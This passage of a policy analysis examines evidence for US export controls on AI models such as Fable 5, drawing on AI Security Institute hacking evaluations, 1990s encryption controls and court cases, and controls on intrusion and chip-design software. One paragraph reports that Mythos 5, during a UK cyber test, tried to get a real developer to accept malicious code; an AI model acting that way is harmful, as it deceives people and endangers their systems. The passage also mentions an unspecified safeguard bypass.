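Officials need to know exactly what a tester did. Good evidence describes the test, compares the result with a baseline such as an earlier model or a human expert, draws on enough trials to rule out luck, gives other models' results on the same test, and comes from a tester with no stake in the outcome.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, comes close to this in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The institute tested Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It completed the whole attack in three of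 ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the institute can compare models directly because it has run the same hacking tests since 2023.

Krikorian notes that GPT-5.5 completed the institute's simulation twice in ten tries, and describes Mythos Preview as only slightly better. With so few attempts, the two results don't show which model is better. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses what happened in the failed attempts.

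Tests of this kind measure a model's ability but reveal little about its safeguards. The institute said its test conditions for Mythos 5 do not reflect the model's commercial use, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 also lacks the filters in Fable 5, so its score cannot show what an ordinary Fable 5 customer could do. The Mythos 5 test also shows why testers should keep full records. After the model tried to get a real developer to accept malicious code, which the developer refused, the institute searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior it had missed.

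Findings also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If abilities doubled every 4.7 months, they would more than double during a 180-day denial order. A model that was well ahead of its competitors when BIS restricted it might be ordinary before the restriction ended, so BIS should date its findings and say when it will test again.

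The US counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Rasser reports that it has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who signed the order, can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will, so a CAISI finding would be independent of Anthropic but not of him.

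CAISI's work on Fable 5 is hard to assess from outside. Krikorian writes that the administration told its testing unit to stop publishing while the order was carried out. The main public account of CAISI's favorable view of the safeguards comes from Anthropic. Without seeing the tests and results, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI tried the method Amazon found, or how often.

Officials may object that they cannot wait months for good evidence. Rasser proposes a 72-hour review that would check one specific claim against results the government already holds from testing before release. That seems feasible for a reported bypass, since the reviewers would know what to try. It would be much less useful for a danger nobody had tested for.

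### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an independent tester runs the same simulated attack on a company network 100 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Successes in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, safeguards on | 2 | 10% |
| Closed model, safeguards bypassed | 40 | 92% |
| Freely downloadable foreign model | 10 | 41% |

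The last column assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody stops the attacker after a failure.

Bypassing the closed model's safeguards raises its successes from 2 to 40, a 20-fold increase that shows how badly the safeguards failed. But a foreign intelligence service can already use the downloadable model, which succeeds 10 times, so it gains the difference between 10 and 40. With 100 attempts per model, a gap of 30 points is too large to be due to chance. If the tester had made only ten attempts with each model and seen four successes against one, a gap at least that large would appear about 30 percent of the time even if the models were equally good.

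The closed model may also mostly save the attacker time. An attacker using the downloadable model has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The closed model saves some effort if the target ignores failed attacks, but a high success rate on the first attempt matters much more if the target notices them.

Now suppose instead that the downloadable model succeeds 38 times. The two-point gap could easily be luck, and the legal conclusions change:

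| Test | Downloadable model succeeds 10 times | Downloadable model succeeds 38 times |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk of diversion | Good support, if BIS also has evidence of a route to military-intelligence users | Weak support, since those users would gain little. BIS could still argue that any gain is unacceptable |
| Essential to national security | Some support, but the agencies still have to identify the technology | Foreign development and effectiveness both count heavily against a control |
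| Specific and articulable facts | Not met without facts about a particular party | Also not met without such facts |
| Imminent violation | Not met without a likely breach of export law | Also not met without a likely breach |

Success rates alone cannot satisfy the Entity List or temporary denial tests. If BIS learned that a foreign laboratory had opened 200 accounts under false names to help its country's army attack power stations, it could probably list the laboratory even if the downloadable model would have worked just as well. If BIS had already required a license and a reseller kept opening accounts for customers in Moscow, BIS might have grounds for a temporary denial order regardless of the model's success rate.

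The figures also show why it matters whether BIS controls the weights or access to the model. Once the developer fixes the bypass, the hosted model succeeds twice in 100 attempts, so it is less useful to an attacker than the free model and there is little reason to restrict access to it. But someone with the weights could remove the safeguards, so BIS could still rely on the figure of 40 to justify controlling the weights.

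### The public record of June 2026

The first question, about the model's ability, has the clearest public answer. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model" and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model. Commerce could therefore show from public statements that someone who completely removed Fable 5's safeguards would have a powerful hacking tool.

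Much less information is public about how far the bypass removed those safeguards. Amazon's method worked at least once, but neither side has published how often it worked before the fix or what happened when someone tried it on harder targets.

The third question, about who could use the model and for what, has no public answer. Neither Lutnick's letter, as reported, nor any later official statement named a military-intelligence organization that had tried to use either model. This is the biggest gap in the case under section 744.22, which requires a risk from those users specifically.

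Anthropic's comparison is the best evidence of what the bypass added to existing tools, but it falls short of the standard for good technical evidence. Anthropic named the other models and published its conclusions, but it didn't say how many attempts each model needed, and it had an obvious interest in the result. The comparison has some outside support. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and said that Amazon's researchers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Like Anthropic's comparison, her review covers only what Amazon asked.

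Later events suggest that a narrower measure was available. Commerce exempted trusted institutions after two weeks. Four days later it lifted the license requirement in return for security commitments (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. The government can reply that it needed the order's pressure to get these commitments, and that the new filter did not exist on June 12. Those points might justify a short emergency order, but they do not explain why the order had no end date.

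Bao reports in the Chinese-language article *上线仅四日就遭下架* that one official gave Axios a different reason for the order. The official said the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take weeks. This would be a sensible reason for a temporary control, but it concerns how vulnerable American systems were, and it meets the test in section 744.22 only if the expected attackers included foreign military intelligence. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days without saying whether the hardening was complete.

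The four House members asked Lutnick most of these questions in the letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In S&P Global's account of his July testimony, Kessler did not answer them.

Classified evidence could well provide some of the missing answers. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign military service had opened accounts with Anthropic but be unable to say so without revealing how it knew. The NSA might have used the bypass to attack harder targets and have good reason not to publish instructions. Section 4817 provides for the use of classified evidence.

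Secrecy explains other gaps less well. Commerce could have published how many attempts its testers made, how often they succeeded and how other models did on the same test without describing the method. It could also have said whether it considered a narrower order, and why a customer in Canada needed the same license as one in Russia.

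## What encryption controls show about restricting software

Encryption is the software that the US government has tried longest to keep from foreigners. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, which protects banks but also makes spying harder for intelligence agencies. Before 1983, companies needed an individual State Department license for every export. By 2000, they could send most products to most countries after a technical review. In between, officials and exporters argued about whether foreigners could get encryption elsewhere, lost sales and secret evidence, so this history helps show whether a restriction on AI models can work and survive in court.

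### The munitions list and the 40-bit limit

The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and body armor. The entry covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", regardless of its use. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, describes two main purposes of the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials expected to lose some of their ability to read foreign messages eventually. The other was to let the government learn about new products and influence their design when exporters applied for the required permission.

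Officials gradually made exceptions. Banks could get strong encryption, and products that only checked identities or detected tampering moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. In 1992 an agreement with software publishers opened that list to mass-market programs that used one of two approved ciphers with a 40-bit key.

A 40-bit encryption key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one such key in eight days by trying values in turn on a single $83,000 graphics computer. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried all of them in 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 56-bit key would have taken the same machine up to 2,700 years.

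The council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Even so, key length is a better measure than the computing threshold in the 2025 rule on AI diffusion, because it determines exactly how long someone must search to guess the key. The 40-bit figure still went out of date within about three years. A threshold for AI models would probably go out of date sooner, because models improve faster and are harder to measure.

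The limit also affected Americans, though no law restricted what they could use at home. Many vendors sold the weak version of a product everywhere because they did not want to maintain two. Programmers who distributed Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities, often removed all its encryption code to avoid trouble, including the parts that checked identities. The State Department and the NSA even claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but let users add their own, although the regulations did not mention such programs. The State Department had published the detailed conditions for the 40-bit exception in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

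It is less clear how well the controls worked. Critics cited a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996 and judged the foreign ones about as good as the American ones. Supporters replied that few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, so a limit on American products affected what most people used.

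The committee thought both sides were partly right. The controls had slowed the spread of encryption, but major powers made their own and a motivated user could download a program. Few Americans used encryption either, so its rarity abroad was weak evidence that the controls were working. The controls seem to have most affected ordinary customers, who used whatever came with their software, and least affected foreign militaries determined enough to build their own encryption. That is discouraging for an order under section 744.22, which is supposed to stop foreign military intelligence.

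The best-known attempt to enforce the rules against an individual ended without a prosecution. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American engineer, published PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and someone posted it on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. By 1993, when Zimmermann described its history to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, PGP had "spread organically" far beyond its first users. Federal prosecutors in California investigated whether anyone had exported it illegally. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put it on the internet. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), the prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, declined to give their reasons and cautioned against drawing conclusions about policy. The case left open whether posting a program was an export, but it showed that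 investigators can frighten a developer for years without recovering any copies of the program.

### Three lawsuits over source code

No court ruled on Zimmermann's case, but three other men sued. Their cases all concerned source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

#### Karn

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code for several ciphers. The department answered that it had no jurisdiction over the book. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department told him the disk was a munition. He lost two appeals within the department and then sued.

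In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) ruled for the government. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the munitions list, so Richey dismissed the claim that the distinction was arbitrary. On free speech, he assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code. He found that officials cared about what the disk could do in foreign hands, not any idea in it, so he applied the lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, the government may incidentally restrict some speech if it has the power to act, furthers an important interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

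Karn objected that the ciphers were already available abroad, so the restriction could not further any interest. Richey replied that the court "will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision". He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn had conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort. That reasoning is fair for a control that only aims to cause delay, although the delay here was the time it took to type or scan part of a book.

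An appeals court sent the case back to the trial court in 1997, after President Clinton had moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. No appeals court ever decided whether the government could treat the book and the disk differently.

#### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to protest export rules. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input into a short output of fixed length, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. Bernstein wanted to publish it as an academic paper, as source code and as instructions in English. The State Department told him that he needed a license for all three, and cleared the paper only after he sued.

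Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a divided appeals panel agreed with him. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) concluded that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. It did not matter that a computer could also use the code, or that the rules covered only exports, because Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake.

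Courts sometimes accept a licensing system for speech if it has strict safeguards. Fletcher took three from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court case about film censorship: a short, fixed time limit, prompt review by a court, and a requirement that the censor go to court and prove its case. Commerce had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and the regulations ruled out judicial review. Because the regulations lacked the first two safeguards, she did not need to decide whether the third was required.

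The government could also have tried to justify the restraint on national security grounds. Fletcher wrote that this would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and that the government had not claimed to meet that test.

In dissent, Judge Nelson compared source code to a tool for building an encryption machine. He argued that most people who export it want the machine and have no interest in discussing how it works, so the rules regulated conduct. He thought Bernstein might still have a good claim about his own academic work, but should not be able to overturn the whole system. Judge Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

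That September, a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion. The larger panel never issued a decision on these questions, so no court has to follow Fletcher's reasoning, though other judges can adopt it.

#### Junger

Peter Junger taught a course in Ohio on computers and the law, and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed an export license. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code without a license, but not an electronic copy.

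In *Junger v. Daley*, the trial judge held that source code was too functional for the First Amendment to protect. Chief Judge Martin (2000) reversed that ruling for a unanimous appeals court. He reasoned that programmers communicate through source code much as musicians do through a score, and the Constitution protects music even though most people cannot read a score. A program's function matters only when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict the program. The government must then show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the restriction will reduce them.

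Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found that the evidence did not settle whether it did in this case. Commerce had just rewritten its rules, so he sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new ones. *Junger* still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It establishes that the First Amendment protects source code, but does not establish a right to export it without a license.

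### What the cases mean for weights

Hoefer writes that the debates after these lawsuits established that governments can control intangible code. That is a fair description of policy, but the courts settled less. The only appellate ruling from these lawsuits that still stands, *Junger*, left open whether the controls were valid.

None of the three judges considered anything like a model's weights. Fletcher's argument depended on people reading source code, and she expressly took no view on object code. Weights are even further from ordinary writing than object code, which is at least translated from something a programmer wrote.

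The best argument for protecting weights relies on Martin's view that something functional can still be expressive. A university group might publish weights so that other researchers can examine how the model works, check the group's claims and build on its method. The weights may convey more to those researchers than the group's paper does. The argument is much weaker for a company that keeps its weights secret and wants to copy them to its own data center in Germany, since Bernstein and Junger were trying to publish their work.

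The cases therefore matter most for open weights. Published software is normally outside the EAR, but in the 1990s Commerce denied that exclusion to encryption source code in electronic form. It could try to deny it to published weights too. A developer would then have a claim similar to Bernstein's, especially if Commerce had no deadline for deciding on a license.

The government also faces a tradeoff in how it classifies weights. When President Clinton moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department, he directed it not to treat encryption software as "technology", because the software was controlled for what it did rather than for the information it contained. This helped the government argue that it was not regulating speech. But in 2025 BIS listed weights as technology, the category that best supports a deemed-export rule for foreign engineers in the United States. If officials call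 weights information in order to cover those engineers, a developer will cite that description against them in a First Amendment case. The label would not decide the constitutional question, but it would make the government's argument harder.

A hosted model's replies are easier to describe as speech because people read them, and customers have made speech claims against the June 2026 order. Such a case could depend on whether the judge follows Richey's approach or Martin's. Richey would not ask whether foreigners could get the same thing elsewhere, while Martin would want evidence that the restriction reduces a real harm. A judge following Martin would probably ask how Fable 5 compared with models that anyone can download.

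### Secret evidence about foreign availability

In 1996, President Clinton and the National Research Council's committee took nearly opposite positions on how much of this argument had to stay secret.

President Clinton (1996), in *Executive Order 13026*, determined that exporting encryption could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad. He added that officials could not disclose the facts about foreign availability to the public or a court "without revealing or implicating classified information". He exempted encryption from the export statute's usual requirement that officials take foreign availability into account. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider it but did not have to act on it.

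The order treated the whole subject as secret when only part of it needed to be. To explain which foreign products were good enough to matter, the NSA might have had to reveal which ones it could break. But anyone could count the foreign products on sale, and Trusted Information Systems had been doing so publicly for years. The order also prevented exporters from using their best factual argument.

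Clinton's order did not stop Bernstein or Junger from suing, since a president cannot remove constitutional rights by executive order. He also had unusual freedom over the statute because it had lapsed in 1994 and presidents were keeping the export rules in force under emergency powers. ECRA is permanent, so a president today probably could not set aside the requirement in section 4817 to consider foreign development. Section 744.22 has no such requirement, so an official using it would have less need for an order like Clinton's.

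The committee had more access to classified information than most critics of the policy. Of its 16 members, 13 had security clearances and received classified briefings. The members included a retired NSA official and people who were deeply suspicious of the government, and the Defense and Commerce departments paid for the study. Dam and Lin, who edited it, describe the usual defense of secret policies as "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". But after their briefings, the cleared members concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified material. The committee published no secret annex, and it recommended that the government progressively relax the export controls but not abolish them.

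The members explained that officials need secret information for immediate decisions about a particular country, such as what its spies are doing. To set general policy, they need to know only that some countries are friendly and others are not. The committee could not rule out that an agency had withheld something, but thought this unlikely because the agencies wanted to make the strongest case they could and several members already knew the agencies' classified work.

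Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, made a serious counterargument in 1982 when he wrote that the reasons for protecting information are often more sensitive than the information itself. In an example from Dam and Lin that supports him, Libya changed its codes and bought better equipment after the press reported that the United States had decoded Libyan messages about a bombing in West Berlin.

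Inman's argument is strongest for individual cases, and the committee's conclusion was about general policy, so both can be right. The same division would suit AI models. Officials could debate in public which hacking abilities justify a control, while keeping secret what they know about particular users. Courts have separate rules on what the government must then tell the affected company.

The committee took 18 months from its first meeting, so its method would be too slow to use before an emergency order. A panel of cleared outsiders could instead review an order afterwards, or set thresholds in advance.

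### From licenses to review and reporting

Commerce took over export controls on commercial encryption in December 1996 through an interim rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration. The bureau at first favored products with "key recovery", which let someone other than the user, potentially the police, obtain the key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the administration then loosened these controls. In 1998 it relaxed them for 56-bit products generally, and for stronger products sold to buyers such as insurance companies and American firms' subsidiaries. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users outside terrorist countries after a government review of the product.

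It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed. The announcement came four months after the government lost before the *Bernstein* panel, but the administration had already been loosening the rules for years. The National Research Council had also warned that licensing decisions could take months or years while companies closed sales in days or weeks.

The new rules took effect in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes their three parts: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licenses for strong encryption going to foreign governments, military organizations and countries of concern. The bureau's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) shows that two years later it still required licenses for code-breaking tools and for products with an "open door" for inserting foreign or custom encryption.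 These open doors were much like the sockets vendors had complained about in the 1990s.

This basic design survives in section 740.17 of the EAR, License Exception ENC. Exporters can classify many ordinary products themselves, though some exporters must send BIS a yearly report. For more sensitive products, they must ask BIS for a classification and usually wait 30 days before exporting widely. Since 2000, programmers have not needed permission to publish encryption source code, but at first they had to tell the government where to find it. In 2021 BIS limited that duty to code using non-standard cryptography.

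The result resembles the settlement that Commerce and Anthropic reached on June 30, 2026. In both cases the government gave up most of its power to block exports and got information in return. But the encryption rules are public and apply to every exporter, while Anthropic's undisclosed commitments bind one company. BIS could do something similar for AI by publishing a rule that requires a review of models above a stated level of ability. It could ask developers for notice when they post open weights, which would burden speech much less than requiring a license.

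### How far the comparison with AI goes

Encryption programs, model weights and hosted access differ in ways that affect whether a control can work.

| | Encryption program in the 1990s | Weights of a closed model | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing; Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages | Low for anyone with access, but running the copy needs costly hardware | The user gets no copy of the model |
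| Foreign availability | Published methods and hundreds of foreign products | Open-weight models, some of them close behind | The same open-weight models, and foreign hosted services |
| Secrecy | Experts prefer public methods that anyone can test | The developer has its own reasons to keep them secret | The weights stay secret, but users see the replies |
| Stopping use after release | Practically impossible | Practically impossible once someone has a copy | The provider can cut off access within hours |

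The size of a large model makes it somewhat harder to export than encryption software. Suppose a closed model has a trillion weights and stores each in two bytes. The file takes up two terabytes, and printing it at 3,000 characters a page would need more than a billion pages, so nobody could export it as a book. But a one-gigabit connection could send it in under five hours, so its size gives little protection against a thief who is already inside the company's network. The greater obstacle is that a thief also needs advanced chips, which BIS controls separately, to run the model at any scale, whereas anyone with a home computer could run PGP.

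The National Research Council's committee thought export controls could slow the spread of encryption products but not contain the spread of knowledge. A competent company could add known encryption methods to a product within a year. Building a leading AI model takes far more computing power and depends on methods that developers do not publish, so a control on weights could delay a foreign competitor for longer. Distillation and open releases shorten that delay.

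William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, sees the June order partly as a repeat of earlier mistakes. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists encryption with satellites, night-vision equipment and semiconductors as cases where strict American controls pushed buyers toward other suppliers and encouraged other countries to develop them. He gives no figures for encryption, and in 1996 the council's committee found that foreign vendors had not yet filled the gap. The risk looks more immediate for AI, because customers who lost access to Fable 5 could already download capable Chinese models.

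Reinsch thinks leaks matter more now than they did when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it, and that technical fixes never last. He prefers to "run faster", meaning develop better technology sooner, but he does not conclude that governments should stop controlling exports, and he admits there may be no right answer.

Hoefer distinguishes two approaches to restricting AI models. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what adversaries can already do. Under the second, which is stricter, a sensitive ability is enough, even if other models have it. Clinton's order on encryption openly took the second approach. Hoefer thinks this approach is more defensible than its critics admit, because a government that waits for proof may find that the ability has already spread and cannot be taken back. He also warns that it could cover nearly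 every leading model, and that agencies may drift toward it because it is easier to administer.

Delay may also be more useful for AI than it was for encryption. Delaying a foreign army's use of strong encryption only postponed the day American intelligence lost access to its messages. If a control keeps a new hacking model from attackers for a few months, defenders can use that time to fix the flaws the model finds, and some of the benefit is permanent. But this works only if defenders have the model. The June order took it away from them too for two weeks, much as the 40-bit limit left Americans with weaker products.

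Central hosting is the biggest difference from the 1990s, and it helps both sides. The government could not recall PGP, while Anthropic took both of its models offline within hours of the June order. This makes a restriction on hosted access far more likely to work. It also weakens the argument that the government must act before it has good evidence, since officials can wait a week and still cut off access. Waiting is still risky because attackers could do damage or distill the model in the meantime, but the argument that a release cannot be undone is much stronger for weights than for access. A provider can also monitor how people use its model and block individual accounts, which no one could do with software on a disk. If a court applied the First Amendment to hosted access, the government would have to explain why it needed to cut off everyone abroad when the provider could have blocked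 only the accounts that worried officials.

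## What other controls on dual-use software show

Encryption controls covered a whole class of products for decades. Since 2012, the US government has also tried to control narrower kinds of software, using several methods it could use on an AI model. It wrote control-list entries for hacking tools with other countries, put a program for analyzing satellite images in a temporary category, and sent private letters to companies that make chip-design software. It also excluded files for 3D-printed guns posted online from the exemption for published software.

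### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. They decide by consensus each December, and each country then writes the changes into its own law. In 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software". BIS later described these tools as a risk because people could use them to spy or to disrupt networks.

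BIS published its version for comment in the Federal Register (2015). Its definition of intrusion software, taken from Wassenaar, has two parts. First, the software must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. Second, it must either extract or change data, or alter how a program normally runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

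This is a reasonable description of how an attack works, but it also describes much of what defenders do. A tester hired to find out whether an attacker could get past a bank's antivirus software has to get past it too. A researcher often proves that a flaw is real by making the program carry out outside instructions. The main difference between these people and a criminal is that the system's owner has agreed, and the definition did not mention the owner.

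The drafters had tried to limit the control's reach. The entries cover equipment and software for producing, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. Intrusion software itself is not controlled, as Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls to Combat Malicious Cyber Activities* explains. But defenders also use the controlled items. BIS acknowledged in 2015 that the entries would include commercial products for testing a network's defenses and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

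BIS proposed to require a license for exports to every country except Canada, and to allow almost no license exceptions. It would normally have refused a license for any product that supported "zero-day" attacks, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Because of the deemed-export rule, an American security company might also have needed a license to discuss an unpublished flaw with a foreign engineer in its own office.

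BIS asked for comments even though rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from the usual requirement to do so. It admitted that it did not know what the rule's effect would be and asked, among other things, whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections under three headings: the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, legitimate work would need too many licenses, and the control on development technology could cripple security research.

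The United States had committed itself to the Wassenaar text, so BIS could not easily fix the definition on its own. American negotiators went back to the group in 2016 and 2017 and won three changes. The entries for tools now referred to "command and control", which described malicious products more closely. The entry for development technology no longer covered information that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The third change excluded products that only deliver basic software updates.

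BIS issued its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule created a License Exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send these items to most countries without a license. ACE does not cover the most heavily restricted countries, such as Iran, or most government users in a longer list of countries. In China, Russia and some other countries, it also excludes private users, unless they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or subsidiaries of US companies, or the export is for reporting a flaw or responding to an attack. An exporter also cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's authorization, a distinction the 2013 definition did not make.

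The second attempt drew only 12 comments, probably because the changes had met most of the objections, although people may also have been tired of the subject. BIS's own figures suggest a modest burden. Exporters made 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing list entries that the rule changed, and only 120 went to countries where they would now need a license. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argues that ACE depends so much on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow set of exports.

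In a remaining complaint, a company warned that it would have to check whether a researcher worked for a foreign government before talking to them, which would discourage people from reporting flaws. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2022) that companies would sometimes have to check, but that without this requirement governments could get the tools through intermediaries. BIS also added the condition about owners to the encryption rules, because an exporter could otherwise have avoided it by adding encryption to a hacking tool, which would have moved the tool under those rules.

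ACE was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

Anyone drafting a control on an AI model's hacking abilities will have the same trouble with definitions. Anthropic has already had it with its filters, which by its account were blocking defensive work too. A condition about the system owner's permission would help, but it is harder to apply to a hosted model than to a product sale. The provider can read the request but usually cannot tell whether the user owns the system or has permission to test it.

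The intrusion software entries may also apply to some of a model's replies. If a model gives a user abroad a detailed, unpublished method for developing intrusion software, the reply is arguably controlled technology under ECCN 4E001, though a finished attack program might not be controlled at all. License Exception ACE would allow many of these exports without a license, so the entry could not have justified the June 2026 order. It is still a better starting point for a narrow control on outputs than a general finding about a whole model would be.

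### Software for analyzing satellite images

In January 2020 BIS used its temporary 0Y521 category to control a type of AI software. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a license to export the software to any country except Canada. The control took effect the day it was published, and BIS accepted comments for the next two months.

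The entry covers software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite and similar images, but only if it does all of the following:

1. It has a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to create examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. It adjusts the positive examples so that differences in scale, color and rotation matter less.
3. It trains a particular kind of neural network, a deep convolutional one, on the examples.
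4. It uses the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

An engineer can use this list to decide in a few minutes whether a product is covered, and could avoid the control almost as quickly. A program is not covered if it takes typed commands instead of having a graphical interface, or if it uses a different kind of neural network from the one specified in the third test. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software for automating* (2020) stresses that only software meeting the technical requirements is controlled.

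BIS was much less precise about its reasons. It wrote that the software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage "or because foreign policy reasons justify control", which only restates the two grounds that the regulations allow. It did not describe a military use or name a country that worried it. The public could comment on the wording of the control but had little information for judging whether the control was needed.

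BIS renewed the entry in January 2021 and again in January 2022, according to the notices collected in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security January 6, 2021* (2021) and *Bureau of Industry and Security January 6, 2022* (2022). BIS had planned to propose the same control to the Wassenaar group, and the renewals imply that it did, since the regulations require such a proposal for renewal. The second renewal ran until January 2023. It is unclear whether BIS then renewed the entry again or moved it to a permanent place on the list. If it did neither, the software dropped off the control list and became EAR99.

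This case weakens the argument that Commerce had to write to Anthropic privately because a public rule would have taken too long. Once the Defense and State departments agree, BIS can publish a 0Y521 entry that takes effect at once. The entry can describe the item by model number, so BIS could apparently have listed Fable 5 by name. Getting that agreement and drafting the entry would still have taken longer than the day or so between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. The satellite-image entry spent at least 20 days in processing after an official signed it.

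The 2020 entry describes one method of recognizing objects, and developers now have others. An entry based on what a model can do, such as taking over a test network in a set number of attempts, would be harder to design around. But it would also be harder to apply, because developers would have to run the test before knowing whether they needed a license.

### Chip-design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design and check computer chips. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, according to Chinese state media cited in Business Day's *US lifts chip software, ethane curbs as China trade war eases* (2025). BIS wrote to all three companies in late May 2025.

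BIS did not publish these letters, and outsiders know their terms mainly because the companies disclosed them to investors. Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a May 23 letter that required a license for two categories of EDA software and technology whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS told Cadence that these shipments posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China. Cadence called the requirements complex and asked BIS to clarify them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025).

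Synopsys published a financial forecast on May 28. BIS's letter arrived the next day, and Synopsys (2025) suspended its forecasts for the quarter and the year.

Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that BIS had usually written to a company about particular customers or destinations of concern, but in these letters it treated all of China as a diversion risk. Chinese customers could keep using software already installed on their own computers but could not get updates or patches. The requirement bound only the companies that received a letter, so a smaller American supplier with a similar product could apparently have kept selling it.

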